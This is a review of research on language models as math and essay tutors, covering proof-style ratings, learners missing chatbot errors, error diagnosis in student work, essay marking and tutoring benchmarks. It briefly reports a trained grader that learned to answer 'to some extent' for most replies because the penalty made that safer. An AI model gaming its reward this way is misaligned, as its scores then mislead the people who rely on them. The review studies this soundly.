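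Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl applied similar reasoning to explanations in a 2008 review, *Why Instructional Explanations Often Do Not Work*. They concluded that an explanation should fit what the learner already knows, cover the underlying principle as well as the procedure, connect to what the learner is working on at that moment, and not replace the learner's own thinking. The terse solution to the rectangle problem assumes too much knowledge for a beginner and does not explain the principle. The longer one does better, but a student who reads it without having tried the problem may get little from it. Christoph Kulgemeyer's review of science teaching similarly concludes that explanations can succeed if the explainer finds out what the learner understands and adapts to it.

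Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether a language model that adapts its explanations teaches more. They recruited 400 American adults who could not set up a simple equation about a fence and gave them three practice problems. In one, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the correct equation for side lengths x and y is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

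After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third group got the same material, and after a wrong answer they also got two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their specific mistake. The fourth group chatted with Gemini, which had instructions to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions. One participant in this group first wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side for the gate. Gemini asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant corrected the equation.

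Neither the personal explanations nor the general one reliably improved scores over just seeing the correct equation, and the personal explanations did no better than the general one. On harder versions of the practice problems, participants who answered guiding questions scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who read explanations. On two questions that went beyond the practised skills, the groups did about equally well.

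That advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the chats took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations. Spending the extra time on practice problems might have helped just as much. The test also came straight after the lesson, so it gives little evidence of what people remembered later. And the personal explanation was added to a general one that may already have been enough. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that a better explanation is the main thing a learner needs.

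Participants who received some explanation rated their feedback as considerably more effective than did those who saw only the correct equation, although they did not reliably learn more. Any benchmark that scores a tutor's replies by how helpful they look could therefore overrate explanations that don't improve learning. Gemini had the correct equation and a prepared explanation in every chat, so its own accuracy on fence problems can't have affected the outcome much. The outcome depended instead on whether it could choose a question that the participant was able to answer.

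### Do the best provers write the best proofs?

Experiments with learners are slow, and nobody runs one for every new model. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) instead measures five properties of written proofs that a model can score automatically. Its benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 difficult high-school competition problems that each have a final answer but also require a full proof. Two models are compared on a problem only if both reached the right answer with a complete argument, so the scores measure differences between correct solutions.

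For conciseness, a model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument. The score is

compressibility = words in the original ÷ words in the shortened version.

A 350-word proof that shrinks to 100 words scores 3.5, which is also the average score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs. When two proofs are compared, the one with the lower score wins, unless the scores are within 10% of each other, which counts as a tie.

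Two other measures use a model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge pairs of proofs. For computational ease, it picks the proof that depends less on heavy algebra or checking many cases. For cognitive simplicity, it picks the one whose argument is easier to follow.

Diversity concerns the range of methods a model uses. Each model solves a problem four times, and the judge sorts the correct solutions by technique. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the shares of solutions that use each technique, the score is the entropy

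H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + …).

Four solutions by the same method give 0, an even split between two methods gives 0.69, and four different methods give 1.39.

Finally, adaptivity measures whether a model can solve a problem by a method someone else has chosen. The team collected 445 techniques from human solutions to 237 of the problems and asked each model to use them. An attempt succeeds only if the solution is correct and uses the technique.

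The team then converts the comparisons into ratings. Leaving aside a correction for the order in which the judge sees the proofs, a model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) of comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points means winning 56% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 73%. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Adaptivity |
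| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1139 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1011 |

Accuracy here requires a complete argument as well as the right final answer. The three most accurate models get the top rating on every measure except diversity. Among the less accurate models, accuracy is a much weaker guide to the other measures. Qwen3.5-397B solves fewer than half as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its correct proofs need less computation and less trimming. Across the 13 main models, the rank correlation between accuracy and adaptivity is 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order), but for the other four measures it is between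 0.2 and 0.4.

Adaptivity is the measure with the clearest use in a classroom, because a teacher usually wants the method the class is learning. Accuracy predicts adaptivity better than it predicts the other measures, which is a point in favour of accuracy, although the team notes that some correlation is inevitable because only correct attempts count.

Cognitive simplicity seems closest to what a beginner needs. Accuracy predicts it poorly, but the 13 models differ so little on it that there isn't much to predict. The highest-rated model would beat the lowest only about 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 was rated highest, and MathArena's human judges also found its olympiad proofs the easiest to follow.

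High ratings do not necessarily indicate good teaching. The beginner's solution to the rectangle problem would score low on conciseness, because someone could delete most of its words without changing the argument. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a novice may need detail that an expert finds tiresome, and that adaptivity is the only one of the five ratings where higher is always better. They measure differences in style that accuracy misses, but they do not establish which style helps which reader.

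A user can also ask for a different style. Mild instructions to be brief raised conciseness by a median of 634 points and strong ones by 1,114, but accuracy fell by 5.5 and 10.9 percentage points, largely because the models skipped steps that needed proof. Asking for an easier argument had a much smaller effect, a median gain of 66 points, which would raise the chance of winning against an equally rated opponent from 50% to 54%. Asking for a harder argument moved the rating by 262 points. The models may already write about as simply as they can on these problems, or they may not know what makes an argument easy.

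A correct solution may also use methods that a student has not learned yet. Models often solved geometry problems, for example, with complex numbers, trigonometry or coordinates. On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions used a technique absent from the human solutions the team had collected. For GPT-5.4 in geometry, the figure was 47%.

When the team included incorrect solutions in the comparison, the ratings of weak models rose. Step 3.5 Flash, which solved 34% of the problems, gained 326 points for computational ease and 142 for cognitive simplicity. Its wrong solutions were often high-level arguments that were pleasant to read because they skipped the hard parts. A learner who judges an explanation by how easy it is to follow could prefer the wrong one.

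### When the explanation is wrong

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners notice a chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for an introductory statistics lesson and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could use the chatbot as much as they liked while working on practice problems. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. A button under each reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

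According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but a gap that large suggests that most believed what they read.

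The practice scores don't directly measure lasting learning, because participants could still consult the chatbot and copy its mistakes. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed both learning outcomes and learners' confidence in their own ability. The design was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could explain some of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain a halving of the score.

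Practice scores dropped more for participants who knew less about statistics. Interviews and surveys suggest why. Some people checked the chatbot's replies only when they conflicted with what they already believed, and beginners have few beliefs about the subject. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, particularly on a topic that was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

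*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a second experiment with quite different results, had 252 learners work through twelve math problems. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model, a second got feedback with errors half the time, a third got feedback with errors every time, and a fourth got none. Learners answered the same questions before and after. The group with accurate feedback improved more than the group with none, as expected, but so did the group whose feedback was always wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant advantage.

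The team thinks that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and worked harder. Those learners did spend more time and report more confusion than learners without feedback. This explanation also fits the weaker result at 50%, since a tutor that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that is often right. But no current model gets all of its feedback on school mathematics wrong. A student has good reason to trust a tutor that is wrong once in twenty replies, and this experiment did not test that case.

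Both studies found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing errors, but the studies disagree about whether errors harm novices more than experts. Steinbach and colleagues found that prior knowledge did not change how much people learned from wrong feedback, while in the statistics lesson it did affect practice scores. The kind of error may explain the difference. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined model feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can spot from those they probably can't. If a student writes €0.30 and the feedback rejects it because the key has 30 cents, the student will be annoyed but not misled. But eight pieces of feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with a nominal one, whose categories don't, and a student new to those terms has no way to notice the mistake.

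Wrong solutions can be useful when the student knows that they are wrong. Teachers sometimes give students erroneous examples and ask them to find and correct the mistake. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues found, in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, that such examples left students more confused and frustrated but improved their learning. Researchers disagree about who benefits most. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl found gains in 2007 only for learners with strong prior knowledge, while Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth found in 2016 that students with little prior knowledge gained most. In both studies the error was part of the lesson, whereas a student who reads a model's unexplained jump to x = 73 has no warning of an error.

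Warning students that an AI tutor can make mistakes is easy, but there is little evidence that it helps. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. Some students read that the tutor could make mistakes, and others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned students asked for more hints (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), which is an odd response to hearing that the tutor is unreliable. Error rates were about the same in both groups. The tutor's hints contained no errors, so the experiment didn't test whether the warning would help students catch one.

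Changing how the chatbot writes may help more. A later study by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners detected logical errors better when the chatbot wrote less, although they did not consult other sources any more often. Conciseness therefore helps beginners in a way that the ProofRank ratings don't capture, but it conflicts with their need for detail. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, fewer learners adopted its wrong answers. The effects on learning were mixed, however, and a constant warning doesn't show learners which replies to doubt.

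Tiffany Li, who led both chatbot studies, suggested to Stevens News that teachers could wait to introduce a chatbot until students have learned the basics and can check its answers. But detailed explanations help most at the very beginning, according to research on worked examples. Teachers could therefore give beginners a fixed set of worked examples, which one person can check in advance, and introduce open conversation with a model later in the course.

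## Judging a student's own work

In an open conversation, a tutor also has to respond to what the student has written. A model that can solve the problem can detect a wrong answer by comparing it with its own. To give more useful feedback, it has to follow a method it might never have used, accept the valid parts, find the first step that fails, and work out what the student was thinking.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, discuss a GSM8K problem about a space station made of three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The station has 72 rooms in all, and the question is how many kitchens it has. The reference solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracts 12 and 7 to get 5 kitchens, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. A student tried it another way:

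| Step | Student's working | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each cylinder has 12 + 7 + x = 19 + x rooms, where x is the number of kitchens | Valid |
| 2 | Three cylinders have 3(19 + x) = 57 + 3x rooms | Valid |
| 3 | 57 + 3x = 72 | Valid |
| 4 | 3x = 15 | Valid |
| 5 | x = 5 | Valid |
| 6 | The whole station has 5 kitchens | Wrong |

None of the first four lines appears in the reference solution, so a tutor can't check them by comparing the two. The tutor has to work out that x, which the student calls "the number of kitchens", means the number of kitchens in one cylinder. With that meaning, the method is valid. Writing an equation for the whole station is less direct than dividing by 3 at the start, but a tutor who steered the student back to the reference method would be treating a valid approach as a mistake.

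The solution first fails at step 6. A careless grader could miss this when comparing it with the reference solution, where 5 also appears as a correct intermediate result. The cause of the error is harder to identify. A student who forgot what x stood for needs to be asked what it counts, while one who thought the question was about a single cylinder needs to reread the question. In either case, the tutor can point to step 4, because 3x is the number of kitchens on the whole station.

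### Finding the error before replying

The "student" in this example was GPT-3.5. The example comes from a dataset that Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) built in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*. They had teachers mark the first wrong step in about 1,000 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. They used model-written solutions because real students' work is confidential, and they acknowledge that real students may skip steps or use looser notation.

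They wanted to know whether a tutor's replies improve if the model diagnoses the error before it writes to the student. Four teachers judged replies to 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them:

| Reply written by | Identifies the root cause | Factually correct | Gives a usable next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, no diagnosis | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, given a broad error category | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
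| GPT-3.5, given a description of the error | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Human teacher | 35% | 45% | 42.5% |

A specific description nearly doubled the share of replies that identified the root cause, but a broad category such as "careless" or "misinterpret" did not increase it. The ratings are noisy, though, because the teachers' agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa between 0.13 and 0.25). They also rated fewer than half of the human teacher's replies as factually correct, which is hard to believe.

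The benefit also depends on a correct diagnosis. Replies from another model, Llama 3 70B, identified the root cause 82% of the time when the description of the error was correct and 42% of the time when it was not.

Srivatsa and colleagues tested several models on finding the first wrong step in these solutions. Each model was given the problem and the student's solution, first without the reference solution and then with it. In a third condition, the model first used the reference to correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible. For the space station problem, that means keeping the first five steps and replacing step 6 with 3 × 5 = 15. The error is then where the corrected version first differs from the student's.

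| Model | No reference | With reference | With corrected version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

Picking a step at random would be correct 18% of the time. The reference solution helped most models, but they still missed the exact step in more than a third of cases. The corrected version helped Llama 3 70B considerably and GPT-4o very little. On harder competition problems, it helped GPT-4o more, raising its score from 44% to 49%.

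Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve math problems, got worse with each addition. One problem shows how this can happen. James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. James will then be 35 and Matt 70, so Matt is 65 now. The student wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, where x is Matt's current age, which makes James twice as old as Matt in five years. Qwen solved the problem correctly when it worked alone, but its "corrected" version of the student's solution kept the reversed relationship, reached x = 30 a few lines later, and then wrote x = 65 to match the reference. Outcome-trained models make the same kind of unexplained jump in their own solutions.

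Across all the models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in a student's attempt at it. This is limited evidence that the two skills differ, because when models solve nearly every school problem, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Qwen is better evidence, since it was strong at solving the problems but the worst at finding students' errors.

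The kind of mistake also affected which step the models flagged as wrong. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to flag a step well after the real error. In Matt's problem, they could flag the answer of 12.5 years instead of the equation that produced it. The student might then recheck the arithmetic, which was correct.

### Students' answers and handwriting

*MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) collected 4,048 solutions from six university students to problems at the level of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Three experts marked the errors and wrote feedback. In one problem, two trains of equal length travel in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster one takes 144 seconds to pass the other. The student correctly found that the faster train gains 400 metres, but gave that as the length of each train. The teacher explained that a train has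 to gain the combined length of both to pass, so the student should have divided by 2.

Llama 3 70B correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 84% of the time, but about three quarters of the solutions in the dataset were right, so approving everything would have scored around 75%. In only 32% of the wrong solutions did the model identify exactly the equations that the experts had marked. GPT-3.5 judged only 41% of solutions correctly, partly because it often marked correct solutions wrong when they skipped a step.

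Hsu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the students' solutions and the experts' marks. With a reference solution, it judged 92% of solutions correctly and found the exact error 40% of the time. But the experts rated its feedback lower than the larger models' feedback. It averaged 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 1.82.

o1-mini was more useful when a student lacked the concept needed to solve the problem (rated 2.55) than when the student made a calculation error (1.65) or gave an incomplete answer (1.44). A student who can't start needs an explanation of the solution, which a good solver can provide without diagnosing anything. When a student's solution was nearly correct, o1-mini often wrote a long reply that missed the specific mistake.

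*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) separated diagnosis from correction more directly. Its benchmark, FERMAT, has 2,244 handwritten solutions to problems for grades 7 to 12. GPT-4o altered correct solutions, the researchers checked the changes, and 43 people copied the results by hand and photographed them. Most of the changes are errors, such as a wrong formula or a misplaced bracket, but 340 are harmless, such as a renamed variable.

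Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76% at correcting the solutions but only 43% at locating the errors. Its balanced accuracy at detecting whether there was an error was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. The correction task allowed any valid method, so a model could correct a solution without finding the error, by ignoring the student's work and solving the problem again. When the researchers made the model detect and locate the error before correcting it, its score fell to 50%, mainly because it failed to detect many errors.

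Some of the difficulty was in reading the handwriting. Four models located 39% to 44% of the errors in photographs of the handwritten solutions and 59% to 66% when the same solutions were typed, so they still missed at least a third.

### Valid steps that the tutor did not expect

A tutor that knows only one good solution may reject a student's step because it differs from that solution. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in propositional logic, where a program can list every valid step. Seven models graded possible next steps in 516 unfinished proofs from tutoring software used in an undergraduate course.

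The grader had to classify each step as the best next step, valid but indirect, or invalid. In a made-up example, the premises are P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", and the goal is to prove R. The best next step is Q. "If not Q then not P" is valid but doesn't bring the proof any closer to R. "If Q then not P" looks similar but doesn't follow. A tutor should encourage the student who writes Q, suggest a shorter route to the one whose step is valid but indirect, and correct the one whose step is invalid.

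All seven models were very good at recognizing the best steps, with F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99. They did much worse on the rest:

| Model | Valid but indirect steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 67 |
| o3 | 41% | 30% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% | 81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 28% | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% | 86 |
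| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% | 98 |

The sum of the two error rates, calculated before rounding, measures how well each model told valid steps from wrong ones. A grader that rejected 30% of steps at random would reject 30% of the valid ones and accept 70% of the wrong ones, for a sum of 100. Llama 3.3 70B did hardly better than random, although its figures come from fewer than 50 cases. Gemini and DeepSeek rejected few valid steps that used unusual methods, mostly because they accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 did best but still misjudged about a third of these steps.

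In one proof, the student knew that the statement "G is false and B is true" was false, and concluded that G and B were both true. That doesn't follow, because both could be false. The tutor's feedback began, "Great job applying double negation here!" A second model reviewed this feedback and suggested a different rule, but never told the student that the step was invalid.

Giving the grader more information made almost no difference. Some graders received only the best next step, others also received the rule and premises behind it, and a third group reviewed another model's feedback as well. The added detail explains why the best step works, but it doesn't show whether a different step is valid. The reference solution is more helpful in the space-station problem because any correct method must end at 15.

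Several features of the study may make the models look worse than they would in a classroom. Models wrote the student steps because the software's logs did not record students' reasoning. Each model apparently graded only the steps it had written, since 516 proofs, seven models and three conditions multiply to exactly 10,836, the number of gradings. A model is probably more likely than another grader to accept its own mistakes. The program also counted a step as wrong if it reached a valid statement but cited the wrong rule, and the models are fairly old.

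An earlier test, *TutorGym* (2025), found a similar bias. Four models graded actions in existing tutoring systems, and none identified more than half of the incorrect ones. On one set of math tutors, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 81% of correct actions but only 25% of incorrect ones.

Yasir and colleagues suggest having conventional tutoring software make the diagnosis and a language model handle the conversation. This suits logic, where 15 rules generate all the valid steps. It would be much harder to do for a history essay, or even for a word problem that students can set up in many ways.

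### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Students produce false positives too. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, give the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". The answer, −3, is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

The study covered 20,964 responses from real students on Eedi, a math learning platform. Each student had chosen an answer to one of 15 multiple-choice questions and written a short explanation. Experts found that 343 responses, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. Two questions accounted for 71% of these, one of them the subtraction above. Question writers can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing better numbers. For example, using (−5) − (−8) exposes the false rule without any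 AI.

Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model, detected 84% of the flawed explanations that accompanied correct answers and approved 94% of the sound ones. A correct answer still seemed to influence its judgment. On model-written solutions to competition problems, it detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong, but 83% when the answer was correct.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), borrows a distinction from school exams, which often give one mark for the answer and another for the method. The grader can approve the method, reject it, or say that the explanation is too short to judge. This third option matters because the explanations averaged only 16 words. The test included 61 flawed explanations and 2,221 sound ones, all with right answers:

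| Model | Flawed explanations detected | Flawed explanations called unclear | Sound explanations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on these data | 57% | – | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 18% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 11% | 18.0% |

Gemma 4, an open model that can run on consumer hardware, detected the most cases of flawed reasoning, but such cases were so rare that most of its warnings were false. It correctly flagged 51 students and wrongly flagged about 400. A mark scheme describing the expected method did not help it detect more flawed reasoning, but reduced the share of sound explanations it rejected from 25% to 18%.

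A teacher who received all these warnings would soon stop reading them. False alarms do less harm if the tutor responds with another question instead of an accusation. A student who solved (−8) − (−5) could try (−5) − (−8), which is useful practice for someone who understands subtraction and reveals the mistake of someone who doesn't. Imran and Bulathwela generated some such follow-up questions but did not try them with students. In Asher and colleagues' fence experiment, guiding students with questions after an error also increased their interest and reduced their frustration.

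These tests suggest that newer models are better at diagnosis but still make enough mistakes to matter. If Claude Fable 5 did as well on the Eedi responses as it did without an answer key in the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues, it would wrongly flag about two sound explanations for each flawed one it caught. Students' work may also be harder to follow than the model-written solutions in that audit.

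### Essays

An essay has no answer key and no first wrong step to find, so the nearest equivalent to accuracy is agreement with an examiner. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led by the University of Cambridge, compares the marks that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave 761 psychology essays with the official marks. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, kept the best one, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

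| University | Essays | Same degree class as examiners | Average difference, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) summarizes this as a match "around half the time", which is the average of the three universities' figures. Most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, so closer to 44% of all essays matched.

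Examiners also disagree with each other, and at Cambridge the models agreed with them about as well as a second examiner might. But when examiners gave an essay 75, the models marked it several points lower on average, which could move it from a First (70 or above) to the class below. When examiners gave an essay 50, the models marked it several points higher. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an unusually high mark is sometimes a generous one. But generous marking of a few essays doesn't explain why the models' marks were also less spread out than the examiners'.

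The models gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These effects were small, but the examiners' marks had almost no relationship with the same features. A student who used the models for feedback on drafts could learn to write longer essays without improving the argument.

A second model's opinion wouldn't reliably catch these mistakes. The three models agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners, and for over 99% of the essays, at least two of them gave the same degree class. A student who got similar marks from two models might reasonably take that as confirmation, even though both had rewarded the same long sentences.

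## Scoring a tutor's replies

Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on college algebra, both as solvers and as tutors. The problems came from existing tutoring software, which generates each problem with a correct solution. As solvers, the models each answered 110 problems. For the tutoring test, evaluators played the student on 30 problems with each model and asked for guidance but not the answer. Two reviewers then read the 150 dialogues and judged whether everything the model wrote was correct and whether the tutoring was high quality. The last two columns show the averages of their judgments.

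| Model | Right answers as solver | Right final answer as tutor | Dialogues free of errors | High-quality dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 90.0% | 61.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| All five | 85.5% | 88.6% | 56.6% | 90.0% |

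In nearly a third of the dialogues, the model reached the right answer but made a mistake on the way. In some, it miscalculated a step. In others, it told the evaluator that a correct step was wrong or rejected a correct answer.

Part of the gap comes from length, because a dialogue has many more chances for an error than a final answer does. If each dialogue had ten tutor messages and errors occurred independently, an error rate of 5.5% per message would mean that about 57% of dialogues contained no errors. The models may therefore have been at least as reliable per message as they were at solving problems, but a student has to read all ten messages and would be exposed to an error in any of them.

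Across the five models, better solvers tended to have a larger share of error-free tutoring dialogues (correlation about 0.75) but a smaller share of high-quality ones (about −0.5). GPT-4 was the weakest solver but tied for the best dialogue quality. Five models are too few to establish either correlation, but the pattern is plausible because knowing more algebra prevents algebra mistakes and has little to do with encouraging students.

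A dialogue also needed only 11 of 20 points, across five criteria including clarity and encouragement, to count as high quality. A tutor rated "fair" (2 points) on four criteria and "good" (3 points) on the fifth would pass. The reviewers agreed closely about quality (kappa 0.85). The reported kappa for correctness is 0.82, but the highest value possible given the two reviewers' totals for each model is about 0.76.

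### From a student's mistake to a score

Holding conversations by hand is slow, and researchers would have to repeat it for every new model, so most tutoring benchmarks fix the conversation in advance. The model receives a dialogue that ends with a student's message and writes the tutor's next reply. A person or another model then scores that reply.

In *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) describe a set of labels for tutors' replies. Annotators choose "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for whether a reply identifies the student's mistake, shows where it is, gives guidance, and makes clear what the student should do next. In one of the paper's examples, a tutor asks for 5 times 6 and the student answers 50. The next reply points out that 50 is 5 times 10 and invites the student to try again. It gets a "yes" for identifying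 the mistake. Another reply in the collection, "That was a very good try!", gets a "no" for the next step.

The collection contains about 4,000 replies, written by seven models and by human tutors, to 491 dialogues about math mistakes. In the shared task, more than 50 teams competed to build programs that predicted the annotators' labels.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a small model to score replies directly. They used about 8,100 pairs of replies to the same dialogue, one better and one worse. In some pairs, the better reply was a teacher's probing question and the worse one was part of the written-out solution. In the others, annotators had labelled both replies on eight criteria, and the better one met more of them. In its simplest form, the training minimizes

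loss = −log σ(b − w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and b and w are the scores of the better and worse replies. If the scorer gives them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 1 and 2, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scorer more strongly. The benchmark then reports a win rate, the share of dialogues in which a model's reply scores higher than the one a human teacher wrote.

A rubric can be more specific because its author knows what this particular student needs. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, had subject experts write 1,490 examples in six science and math subjects at high-school level, more than half of them with an image such as a photo of handwritten work. The model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a solution, or give a hint. Each example has its own rubric of 3 to 39 pass-or-fail criteria. Critical criteria carry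 a weight of 5, minor ones 1, and some serious faults −5. The score is

total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights.

For the student who added 4 and 2 in the problem about Beth's cookies, an invented rubric for a hint might give 5 points for explaining why batches and dozens don't add, 5 for asking how many cookies are in a batch, and 1 for an encouraging tone, and subtract 5 for revealing the answer. A reply that explains the mistake encouragingly but asks no question scores 6 out of 11, or 55%. If it also reveals the answer, it scores 1 out of 11, or 9%.

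Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, compare each reply with a reference reply instead. Their benchmark, KMP-Bench, covers math from kindergarten to grade 8. Language models wrote its 4,600 dialogues from outlines that people had checked. A model grader decides whether the new reply wins, ties or loses on four general criteria and on three more for each teaching principle involved. The six principles are challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning and feedback. The instructions tell the tutor which principles to apply in each reply, so KMP-Bench measures how well a model challenges a student when told to, but not whether it would choose to do so on its own.

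### How closely scorers match people

Four annotators agreed fairly well on the BEA labels, with an average kappa of 0.65. The competing programs had more trouble, as measured by an F1 score averaged over the three possible labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best programs scored 72 for identifying the mistake, 71 for the next step, 60 for locating the mistake and 58 for guidance. A program that always answered "yes" would match 74% of the labels for identifying the mistake but score only 28, because it would never get the other two labels right.

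*bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Roh and Bang, 2025) describes the winning program for the next step, a language model trained to give its reasons before its verdict. At one point, Roh and Bang tried a smaller penalty for confusing "to some extent" with "no" than for confusing "yes" with "no". The model learned to answer "to some extent" for most replies because that was the safer answer under that penalty. A tutor trained on such a grader's scores would learn little about which replies were good.

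The teams' predictions were also wrong more often for the human expert's replies (37% of labels) than for GPT-4's (20%). An automatic comparison of models with experts could therefore be least reliable when scoring the experts. In another track of the competition, the best program was almost perfect at identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply (an F1 of 97), though it probably benefited from knowing that each tutor replied only once to a dialogue. If tutors' styles are that distinctive, a trained scorer could learn to reward a style that happens to go with good labels.

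The labels can be questionable. The dialogue that gave the programs the most trouble is about a picnic with 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for seven people. The question is how much each person gets if everyone gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, then objects that these numbers aren't equal. GPT-4 replied that the calculation was right and explained that the numbers for different desserts didn't have to match. Annotators gave this reply "no" on all four questions. The human expert said the question was confusing and the answer should be 18, which is each person's total, and got a "yes" for locating the mistake. Many students would find GPT-4's reply more useful.

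Macina and colleagues trained a scorer and tested it on 482 pairs of replies, each made up of a novice's reply and an expert teacher's rewrite of it. The scorer rated the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose models used as judges did so less than 70% of the time, even when their instructions included the teaching criteria. But the novices often gave the answer away while the experts gave hints, so a scorer could do well by detecting hints. The test doesn't show that the scorer would rate a hint lower if its mathematics were wrong.

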